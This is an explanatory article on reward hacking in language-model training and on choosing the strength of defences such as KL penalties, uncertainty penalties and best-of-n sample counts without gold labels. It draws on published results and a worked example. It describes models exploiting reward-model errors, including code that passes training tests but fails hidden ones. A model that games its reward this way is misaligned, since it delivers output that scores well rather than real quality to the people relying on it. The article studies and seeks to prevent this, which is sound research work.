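# Choosing the Strength of Reward-Hacking Defences Without Gold Labels

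## What does regularisation strength control, and why can the reward model not choose it?

Reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation, occurs when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect measure of quality and, past some point, its outputs keep scoring better while their real quality falls. Most defences limit this optimisation, and each has an adjustable strength. A setting that is too weak lets the model exploit the measure's errors, while one that is too strong prevents some real improvement. The best setting depends on real quality, which developers cannot easily measure.

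### From preferences to a score

The measure usually starts as preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two responses to it, and which one a person or another AI model preferred. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a response is better than the alternatives, which may all be bad.

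The proxy reward is the score that developers optimise. The gold reward is the signal they would trust as the true measure of quality, and gold labels are individual measurements of it. For open-ended text, the nearest thing to a gold reward is careful human judgement, which is slow and expensive. Simulated studies avoid this expense by using a larger reward model as the gold reward.

Optimisation starts from a reference policy, typically a model already trained to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n keeps the weights fixed, draws n responses from the reference policy, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

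Researchers mostly use the KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved the model. For an optimised policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when π often produces text that π₀ would almost never produce. For best-of-n, the divergence has a closed formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) give in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* as an upper bound that is tight under some assumptions. The formula grows slowly with n, from about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 64 draws to about 10 at 60,000.

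### The dials

| Dial | What it does | More cautious when |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | trains π to maximise average r − β · KL(π‖π₀) | β is larger |
| Uncertainty weight λ | replaces r with r − λ · s, where s estimates the doubt about the score | λ is larger |
| Number of samples n | returns the highest-scoring of n draws | n is smaller |
| Temperature T of soft best-of-n | returns draw i with probability e^(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/T) | T is larger |
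| Closeness weight w | returns the draw with the highest rᵢ + w · cᵢ, where cᵢ is its average similarity to the other draws | w is larger |
| Stopping time t | ends training after t steps | t is smaller |

The KL penalty is still the most common of these in 2026, according to Lambert. Its ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Soft best-of-n approximates that solution without any training. At a temperature near zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature it picks a response at random, which is the same as using the reference policy. The closeness weight instead assumes that a response unlike all the others sampled for the same prompt is more likely to owe its score to an error.

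Uncertainty penalties need an estimate of s. A common approach is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and use their disagreement on a response as the measure of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version that combines the ensemble's mean score with its variance, weighted by λ. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single model and gives two penalties, one based on the standard deviation and one on the variance.

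Penalising the standard deviation rather than the variance changes what the weight λ means. If every reward is multiplied by ten, a standard deviation penalty needs no adjustment, but a variance penalty needs a λ ten times smaller to have the same effect. (The KL weight would have to increase tenfold.) So a λ copied from someone else's experiment carries little information. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compared λ at 0, 10 and 50. At 0 the method behaved roughly like a standard reward model, at 50 the policy failed to explore and learn a stable strategy, and 10 worked best. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), however, reports considerable robustness to the weight. The two papers measure uncertainty differently and their λs are not on the same scale, so these results do not contradict each other.

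Notation also varies between papers, so applying one paper's advice to "raise β" in another paper's setup may have the opposite effect. In the table, β and λ multiply a penalty, so larger means more cautious. Lambert follows the same convention, although the KL weight is β in one chapter and λ with a subscript in another. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) weights the KL term by 1/λ, so a larger λ is a weaker defence. Aminian and colleagues do the same with 1/β, and call β a temperature although it acts as an inverse temperature. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also weight the KL term by 1/β, but use β for the noise in annotators' choices as well.

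### Why tuning on the proxy switches the defence off

If we try several regularisation strengths and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, we always choose the weakest one. This can be proved in a few lines.

Write A(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy and D(π) for its penalty. Take two weights, β₁ smaller than β₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies that maximise A − βD at each. Since each policy is the best one at its own weight,

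A(π₁) − β₁D(π₁) ≥ A(π₂) − β₁D(π₂)

A(π₂) − β₂D(π₂) ≥ A(π₁) − β₂D(π₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (β₂ − β₁)(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0. The policy under the lighter penalty therefore has at least as large a D. Putting that back into the first line gives

A(π₁) ≥ A(π₂) + β₁(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ A(π₂).

The average proxy reward cannot rise as the penalty grows. This also holds when D is something other than a KL divergence, such as an uncertainty penalty or a measure of distance from typical responses. For best-of-n, adding a draw to a pool cannot lower the pool's maximum proxy reward. Lowering the temperature of soft best-of-n cannot lower the average proxy reward either, because it moves probability toward the higher-scoring draws.

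With a KL penalty, the penalised total, A − βD, also fails as a criterion for choosing β. D is never negative, so increasing β can only lower the best achievable total, and choosing β by this total gives β = 0, as choosing by A alone does.

Real training runs, however, do not find exact maxima. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the same monotonic result for a cap on distance from the reference policy, because a looser cap admits every policy that a tighter one did, and possibly some that score better. Wahi adds that a practical search may not improve at every step. An unstable run can lose proxy reward late in training, and a developer who tunes on the proxy will then stop it early. This is a useful way to catch a broken optimiser, but the stopping point has no connection with reward hacking.

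The procedure uses no evidence about the reward model's errors. If the reward model were right everywhere, the correct choice would be to use no defence, and tuning on the proxy amounts to assuming that it is. Knowing the size of the errors would not be enough to choose the strength either, because the damage comes from errors concentrated in the responses that optimisation moves towards. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of best-of-n selection against it does harm.

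### Where the rise-and-fall curve comes from

In the standard picture of reward hacking, proxy reward rises steadily while gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. This picture comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Drawing such a curve takes far too many quality judgements to buy from people, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model throughout.

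With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed d(a − bd) under best-of-n and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy (α and β in the paper). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions at n = 60,000. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Larger proxies gave flatter declines, and more preference data did too, though less consistently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance.

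Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in gold reward mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on selecting for noise, but the gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy did.

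The peak does not come at a standard KL divergence that everyone could copy. Gao and colleagues did find it at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. In their runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. Even within one method, a KL value that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training without a penalty toward the reference policy produced severe overoptimisation in a model of 2.8 billion parameters, at KL values that models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters from the same family reached without immediate collapse.

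How the peak depends on the amount of preference data was unclear until Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the best n, up to 8,192 draws. The gold gain at that point grew very slowly, like the square root of log M. Their theory, which treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve, correspondingly implies that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where p is the share of all possible responses that a given prompt makes relevant. Leaving p aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the optimal budget.

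Slow growth is well supported, since linear and square-root growth fitted much worse in every setting. The exact form is less certain, because the data for the smallest proxy could not separate √(log M) from log M. The rule also gives only how the budget should grow, not its actual value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak.

All of this evidence uses a model as the judge, and Gao and colleagues concede that a gold reward model leaves out one source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. It is therefore useful to have evidence from tasks with right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on legal questions of this kind. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500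 to 0.333. The recorded checkpoints show no rise in accuracy before the fall. So although true performance commonly rises before it falls, a developer cannot count on that pattern.

### A worked example

To illustrate the problem numerically, we can follow Khalaf and colleagues and replace each response's proxy reward with its proxy percentile u, which is its rank among the reference policy's responses on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes u uniform under the reference policy. Suppose the true reward is u − 0.5u⁹.

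The second term hardly matters for most responses, subtracting only 0.001 at the median, but it becomes large near the top. True reward rises to about 0.74 around the 83rd percentile and then falls to 0.5 at the top, so the response that the reward model ranks highest has about the same true reward as a mid-ranked one.

The highest of n uniform draws, u, has density n·u^(n−1), so the mean of u^k is n/(n + k). Best-of-n therefore has an expected proxy percentile of n/(n + 1) and an expected true reward of n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 9).

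| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy percentile | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.646 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 0.621 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 0.546 |

True reward peaks at n = 6. The sixth draw adds 0.024 to the first term and 0.021 to the amount subtracted. The seventh adds 0.018 and 0.019, so it lowers true reward, as does every draw after it. Khalaf and colleagues call such a turning point the hacking threshold. By n = 64, more than half of the gain over the reference policy is gone. Unlike in Gao's fitted curve, true reward here levels off at 0.5 as n grows, slightly above the 0.450 with no optimisation.

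Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, any bounded true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The claim is too broad. If we add 0.5u²⁰⁰ to the example, so that the reward model is right again about the very best responses, expected true reward rises to 0.673 at n = 7, falls to 0.648 near n = 30, and then climbs toward 1. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but it is an assumption about the gold reward, so proxy scores cannot confirm it.

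The errors need not be widespread to matter. In one of their simulations Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and truth in only the top 5 per cent. From about 50 draws onward, soft best-of-n at the right temperature earned 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n. (HedgeTune, their procedure for finding the right setting, needs true scores to work from.)

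The best n depends on the true reward, even when the reward model stays the same. If the true reward is u − u⁹, the best n falls from 6 to 3. If it is u, every extra draw helps, so no finite n is best. The table's KL and proxy columns are identical in all three cases.

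## How do developers and researchers choose the strength today?

Most developers start from a weight that worked in an earlier paper or on a smaller model, try a few values around it, and keep the one whose outputs do best on benchmarks. They usually read some of the outputs too. Some researchers tune more carefully, on a development set of prompts with trusted scores. MBR-BoN, a variant of best-of-n, was tuned this way. The most detailed public accounts of ordinary practice come from Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its training recipes along with its models.

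### Inherited values and small sweeps

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes Ai2's recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. One stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and has its own β, equivalent to a KL weight. Ai2's developers took candidate settings from earlier papers and compared them by average benchmark score, starting from a model that scored 55.7. With three passes through the data and a fixed learning rate, a β of 2 gave 46.8, 5 gave 53.4, 10 gave 55.2 and 15 gave 55.7. (These runs used a length-normalised variant of DPO, which needs a larger β than the ordinary kind.)

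On their own, those four runs suggest that the largest β is best, but it only left the model as good as it was before training. The problem was too much training. With β at 5 and a single pass through the data, the score rose to 57.3, the highest in the comparison. The weight β, the learning rate and the number of passes all limit how far a model moves, so a sweep over one of them can mislead when another is badly set. Ai2 kept β at 5 for its final models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and searched again only over the learning rate for the larger one.

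The next stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. The developers tried KL weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, went up to 0.15 for the final 8-billion-parameter runs based on earlier results, and settled on 0.05. For the 70-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* gives the weight as 0.07 in a table and 0.7 in the text. The KL divergence in that run stayed well below 1, which the developers attributed to a low learning rate, though a weight of 0.7 would also have kept it low. The 0.05 figure is unambiguous but still easy to misapply, because a correct answer in this setup earned a reward of 10. If a correct answer earns 1, the equivalent weight is 0.005.

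The developers also chose when to stop. They tested the model every 100 steps (every 40 for the larger one) and at every size kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run. For the smaller model, they picked the checkpoint that did best on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit. The final strength therefore depended on both the KL weight and the stopping time, and the developers used benchmark scores to choose both. Some runs scored up to 89.4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, against 87.6 for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Lower KL weights generally led to more divergence and lower average scores, although in one comparison the run with the largest divergence had the highest average.

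Repeatedly using the same benchmarks to make choices can cause a kind of overfitting. Ai2 guarded against this by reserving a second group of benchmarks for finished models.

### Reading samples

*Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of Ai2 models, describes a more subjective step. For the everyday chat version, the developers ranked checkpoints by average score and broke ties using benchmarks that give longer answers little advantage. They then ran a "vibe test", trying the model themselves to find faults the benchmarks would miss. These tests could change which model they chose. After preference tuning, they almost always preferred a model with shorter, more direct answers to one with better maths scores, and they chose usability over the scores.

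Reading a model's answers is a good way to catch gross failures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) includes an answer from a model optimised against a single reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model names the right one and then repeats for most of a long paragraph that the airport is a major hub. But nobody can tell a KL weight of 0.03 from one of 0.05 by reading a few dozen answers, and a reader may well like the same padding or confident tone that the reward model scores too highly.

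Benchmarks can separate closer settings, though less well for open-ended tasks. When Ai2 repeated its evaluations, the standard deviation was about 0.25 points on MATH but 1.24 on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chat responses with those of another model. A one-point difference on AlpacaEval between two KL weights could easily be chance. Repeating every run would help, but evaluation already took 10 to 20 per cent of the compute while Ai2 was developing the recipe, and reinforcement learning runs took too much compute for the developers to try every combination. They worked out the data mixture on a 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one.

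Developers sometimes stop training because they run out of compute. Ai2 first released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps, when its compute ran out. Most scores rose or held steady over the additional steps. On IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, the model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 during the first 750 steps, then to 69.1 by the end of the longer run. The decline might be due to reward hacking or to a change of style that the judge happens to rate lower, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

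### Dropping the KL penalty

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with no KL penalty at all. The developers describe this as common practice, citing three other recipes (GLM-4.5, DAPO and Dr GRPO), and say that removing the penalty allows freer updates without causing overoptimisation or instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and maths problems, gives a more mundane reason. Its developers had two H100 processors, which could not hold both the model in training and the reference policy. (In DPO, Ai2 saved that memory by computing the reference probabilities in advance, but this works only when the responses are fixed. Reinforcement learning produces new ones at every step.)

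There is a good argument for dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers, since a reward without errors needs no defence. But about a fifth of Ai2's training prompts were general chat, where a language model judged the responses. The developers also found overoptimisation when they trained on a single type of task. Training only on instruction following raised IFEval scores while AlpacaEval scores fell, and a mixture of tasks largely avoided this trade-off. The single-task runs had higher training rewards, so choosing by reward would have favoured them. The claim that removing the penalty is harmless for Olmo 3 therefore applies to a particular mixture of tasks, which itself acted as a defence against overoptimisation.

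Recipes that remove the penalty still clip each update, which limits how far a single step can change a token's probability. But this limit is relative to a recent version of the model, so many small steps can still move the model far from the reference policy.

Other experiments show that the penalty sometimes keeps training from breaking down, a separate problem from reward hacking. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL weight of 0.04 for its baseline because, when the reward came only at the end of a task, the error rose during training without a penalty. This penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, because the experiment had no separate reference model. A small penalty may not be enough even for stability. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with a weight of 0.001 on an arithmetic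 puzzle collapsed to zero reward around step 900. The researchers tried no other weight in that setting and say that a stronger one might have worked. If a developer raises β until training stops crashing, the resulting value may still be far too weak or too strong for the errors in the reward.

### Why coding and mathematics are easier

Programming problems allow a direct check for reward hacking. The developer uses some tests to calculate the reward and keeps others hidden. A correct program passes both groups, while one that merely returns the expected outputs for the training tests fails the hidden ones. The hidden pass rate can therefore act as a gold label. The developer can train at several defence strengths and see which model passes the most hidden tests, without paying anyone to judge the outputs. Mathematics problems with known answers can be used in the same way. They are especially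 useful when a learned reward model supplies the training signal, because the known answers can reveal the reward model's errors.

These labels are good but imperfect. HumanEval+ adds tests to the programming problems in an older benchmark, HumanEval. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model solved 83.9 per cent of the problems under the original tests and 79.2 per cent with the extra tests, so some of the programs that had passed were wrong. The tests may also be wrong. For part of its training data, Ai2 had a language model write both solutions and tests. Ai2 kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, then deleted the tests that had failed. This removes many bad tests, but it removes good ones when the solution is wrong. In mathematics, the checking program must first find the final answer in the model's response, and Ai2 found that a more flexible method of finding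 it raised some scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

A request for advice, a summary or a short story has no hidden test. Many different responses would be good, so comparing one with a stored answer reveals little about its quality. Another model can score quality automatically, but it makes errors of its own. The remaining option is to pay people to judge the outputs at every candidate setting.

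One shortcut is to choose the strength on mathematics, where the answers are known, and use it everywhere. This would be reasonable if the exact strength did not matter much, and several papers suggest that it does not.

### Are some methods insensitive to their strength?

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with an uncertainty penalty for best-of-n. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. Because the network is trained only on these, it should predict badly on strange responses, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty s. Training requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels. The method then picks the response with the highest r − λ · s.

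The researchers trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K's training questions, with responses from a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. They drew up to 512 responses to each test question and counted the chosen response as right only if it gave the correct answer. They also rescaled the rewards and the uncertainties to have the same spread, so that λ would directly express the influence of the penalty. The sweep on GSM8K gave these accuracies:

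| Weight in the sweep | Equivalent λ in r − λ · s | Accuracy at the best N (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model alone) | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1.0 (penalty alone) | no finite value | 81.3 | 79.8 |

The second column is needed because the weight in the sweep does not match the λ in the formula. Yu and colleagues label the row with a weight of 1 as the penalty alone, but plain subtraction would give the reward and the penalty equal influence at that weight. The weight seems to be a mixing proportion, with a score of (1 − λ) · r − λ · s. If so, dividing each weight by one minus itself gives the equivalent λ for the formula. A reader who put the table's 0.8 into the formula would be using a weight of about 0.44 on the table's scale, well short of the best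 setting.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the method is "relatively robust" to the weight and does not need delicate tuning. Their results support this for weights of 0.6 and above, where scores at N = 512 stay within 1.2 points of each other. Below 0.6 the choice matters a great deal, and a weight of 0.2 recovers only 1.3 of the 9.8 points that the best weight recovers. A reader could easily choose 0.2 by following the paper's appendix, because its text recommends 0.2 as a moderate strength, while its table of settings lists 0.8.

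A flat curve can also mean that the penalty does little good at any strength. This was the case when the researchers replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, and accuracy at N = 512 stayed between 71.2 and 74.9 per cent at every weight.

Changing the task causes a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues applied the predictor they had trained on GSM8K to MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

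| Selection by | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Mixture | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K the mixture is about a point more accurate than the penalty alone (a weight of 1.0), but on BIG-Bench Hard it is half as accurate at N = 512. The mixture's GSM8K result closely matches the 0.8 row of the sweep, so the mixture probably uses the weight that scored best on that task. The difference on MATH-500 is much smaller, and the confidence intervals nearly overlap.

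Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the best weight varies with the task and should be larger when the reward model is less reliable. This is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing how unreliable the reward model is, which they learned on BIG-Bench Hard by checking its choices against the correct answers. Their theory covers a simplified linear case, in which the reward model is exactly right about typical responses and errs only in other directions. The right λ in that case is proportional to the size of the error, which again has to be known. All of these tasks have definite answers. If the best weight changes this much between two sets of reasoning problems, there is little reason to expect one chosen on mathematics to suit open-ended writing.

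The GSM8K result may also partly reflect formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues explain that many responses to easier problems contain the right answer but not in that form. The penalty helps by filtering these out. A more lenient check of the answers might have favoured a different weight.

They also used correct answers to choose the complexity of the predictor network. More complex networks matched the reward model's activations about twice as closely as simpler ones, but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4 and 80.2 per cent, against 81.3 to 82.2). A developer without correct answers would naturally have made the wrong choice by picking the network with the lower training error.

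In 2023, Coste and colleagues wrote that most reasonable weights for their ensemble penalty worked well, so there was "potentially no need to tune this hyperparameter". But they had scored a sweep of weights with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and without it they could not have said which weights were reasonable. They also used the gold scores to choose the KL weight, and the right value depended on the method. With the ensemble penalty, a KL weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation. With a single reward model, it took a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance a good deal.

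λ had a much sharper effect in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, where 10 worked and both 0 and 50 did badly. The researchers tested only those three values, so the good range could be wide or narrow. They measured uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's predicted reward distribution and those of other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1. This helps to explain why the useful λ was so much larger than in the ensemble work. They compared the runs by having GPT-4o-mini judge each model's responses against those of GPT-4o. By these win rates, the run with the new method peaked at step 960 and the run with a standard reward model peaked at step 640.

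For comparison, the researchers in that paper also trained a policy with an ensemble and a variance penalty, using a default weight of 0.5 from earlier work. Coste and colleagues had found the same value best for best-of-n with their own reward models. The resulting policy reached a win rate of 47.8 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for a single standard reward model and 54.7 per cent for the new method with its λ of 10. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, which needs no weight, reached 50.3 per cent. The variance penalty may work less well, or 0.5 may have been the wrong weight for reward models with a different scale. Telling which would require a sweep for the older method as well.

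## Can preference data already collected choose the strength?

The sweeps of λ described so far all needed correct answers or gold scores for the outputs at each setting. Preference pairs held out to test the reward model would require no new labels, but developers usually cannot use them to choose λ, because the pairs compare ordinary responses and reward hacking happens on unusual ones. Reweighting existing labels to imitate an optimised model's outputs works better, but only while the optimisation is mild.

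### Scoring the pairs at each λ

For each held-out pair, the developer takes the proxy reward r and the uncertainty s of both responses. At each candidate λ, they compute r − λ · s for both and check whether the response people preferred scores higher. They keep the λ that ranks the most pairs correctly. A smoother version keeps the λ with the highest average log-likelihood, log σ(Δr − λ · Δs), where Δr is the preferred response's reward minus the other's and Δs is the same difference in uncertainty.

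Existing preference data can help choose a defence's strength only if changing the strength changes the reward scores. The number of samples, the stopping time and the KL weight all leave r(x, y) unchanged, so accuracy on the preference data is the same at every setting.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used preference data for a related purpose while training agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. For each reward predictor, the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons (about 37 per cent) and adjusted a penalty on the predictor's weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sound use of held-out preferences because they show whether a reward model has memorised its training data, but choosing how hard to optimise against the finished model is a different problem.

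λ affects the order of a pair only through the difference between the two responses' uncertainties, so it has no effect when they are equal. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.30, and the other has a reward of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The order changes only when λ exceeds 0.5/0.05, or 10.

A good penalty makes this worse. If the penalty that Yu and colleagues use were perfect, it would be zero on every ordinary response, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would be the same at every λ.

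In practice, an ensemble penalty can be large even on ordinary text. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs. On a scale of 1 to 20, the median variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about 2.

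However, much of this disagreement cancels within a pair. On reasoning prompts, the median variance of the difference between the two scores was only 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviations of two scores can never differ by more than the standard deviation of their difference, so in at least half of the reasoning pairs the penalty, typically about 2.1 points, differs between the two responses by roughly 0.1 or less. On chat prompts the same limit is 1.2 points, which is enough to reorder many pairs.

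Even where λ does change the order, its best-fitting value may only reflect people's taste in ordinary responses. At λ = 0, the slope of the average log-likelihood is minus the average of (1 − σ(Δr)) · Δs. A small positive λ therefore raises the likelihood only if people tended to prefer the less uncertain response, where the pairs that the reward model predicts badly count most. If people like unusual answers, the procedure will set λ to zero, however badly the reward model fails on the strange text that optimisation produces.

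### How a proxy can be 93 per cent accurate and still get hacked

In the worked example, true reward, u − 0.5u⁹, falls once the proxy percentile u passes about 0.83. If we draw two responses at random from the reference policy, the proxy orders them wrongly when the higher-ranked one is past the turning point and the lower-ranked one is truly better. Writing v(u) for the lower percentile with the same true reward as u, the chance of this is

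2 ∫ (u − v(u)) du, taken from u = 0.83 to 1,

which comes to 7.4 per cent. The proxy therefore orders 92.6 per cent of random pairs correctly, an excellent result for a reward model. Yet best-of-64 against this proxy loses more than half of the available gain.

This is because the pairs and the optimiser sample different responses. A random pair includes a response from the proxy's top 5 per cent about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²), while best-of-64 returns one about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). The proxy is always wrong when both responses in a pair are past the turning point, but only 3 per cent of pairs are of this kind.

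The procedure could succeed here if the developer had a penalty equal to u⁹. Then λ = 0.5 would reproduce the true reward exactly, and accuracy on correctly labelled pairs would rise from 92.6 to 100 per cent. But the errors in this example cover a sixth of all responses, which favours the procedure. If true reward were u − 0.5u⁹⁹ instead, the decline would start at about the 96th percentile, and the proxy would order 99 per cent of pairs correctly. The best n would still be only 15, and by n = 64 true reward would have fallen from 0.872 to 0.788.

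With a penalty of u⁹⁹, the right λ would change the order of about one pair in a hundred, so only around ten of 1,000 held-out pairs would help show whether the penalty is an improvement. If people's recorded choices are right about three-quarters of the time, seven or eight of those ten would favour the penalty and the rest would count against it. That is weak evidence for having a penalty at all, and it is too little to distinguish a λ of 0.5 from one of 0.4, because those two values disagree on even fewer pairs.

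### Does accuracy predict the quality of the optimised model?

Each λ gives a slightly different version of the original reward model, so choosing λ by held-out accuracy means choosing between reward models by held-out accuracy. Researchers have studied how well that works.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, optimised a policy against it, and compared the resulting gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which they ran without a KL penalty.

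Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, though 0.75 seems stronger than that. They also found that proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. This matters more for choosing λ, because the candidates in a sweep are all versions of one reward model and will often have nearly the same accuracy.

They also worked out how a proxy's accuracy would relate to d, the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real, if the proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise. They solved the relationship numerically, but it can be written as accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π. An accuracy of 75 per cent gives d = 0.5, and 92.6 per cent gives d = 0.95. A proxy with only this fault would need no defence, but the proxy in the worked example also has 92.6 per cent accuracy, and its best n is 6. In the experiments, some proxies behaved like the noise model,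 with almost no decline, while others of similar accuracy declined noticeably.

This study doesn't support the likelihood version of the procedure either. Expected calibration error, which measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the final result for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. Likelihood depends on both calibration and accuracy, so a λ that improves likelihood may only have corrected overconfident predictions.

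*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence in favour of accuracy. It tested 113 reward models on a harder benchmark, in which the model must usually pick the one good response out of four, and then used each model to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is a good reason to consult such a benchmark when choosing a reward model for mild best-of-n. But the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which is not true of versions of one reward model at different λs.

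Benchmark accuracy mostly stopped predicting results under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that accuracy helped to identify the bad ones, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar results. Some high scorers did badly because they came from a different family of models than the policy. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over a variety of settings. This is reasonable for comparing reward models, but it hides most of the damage from optimising too far, which a developer needs to know about when setting the strength.

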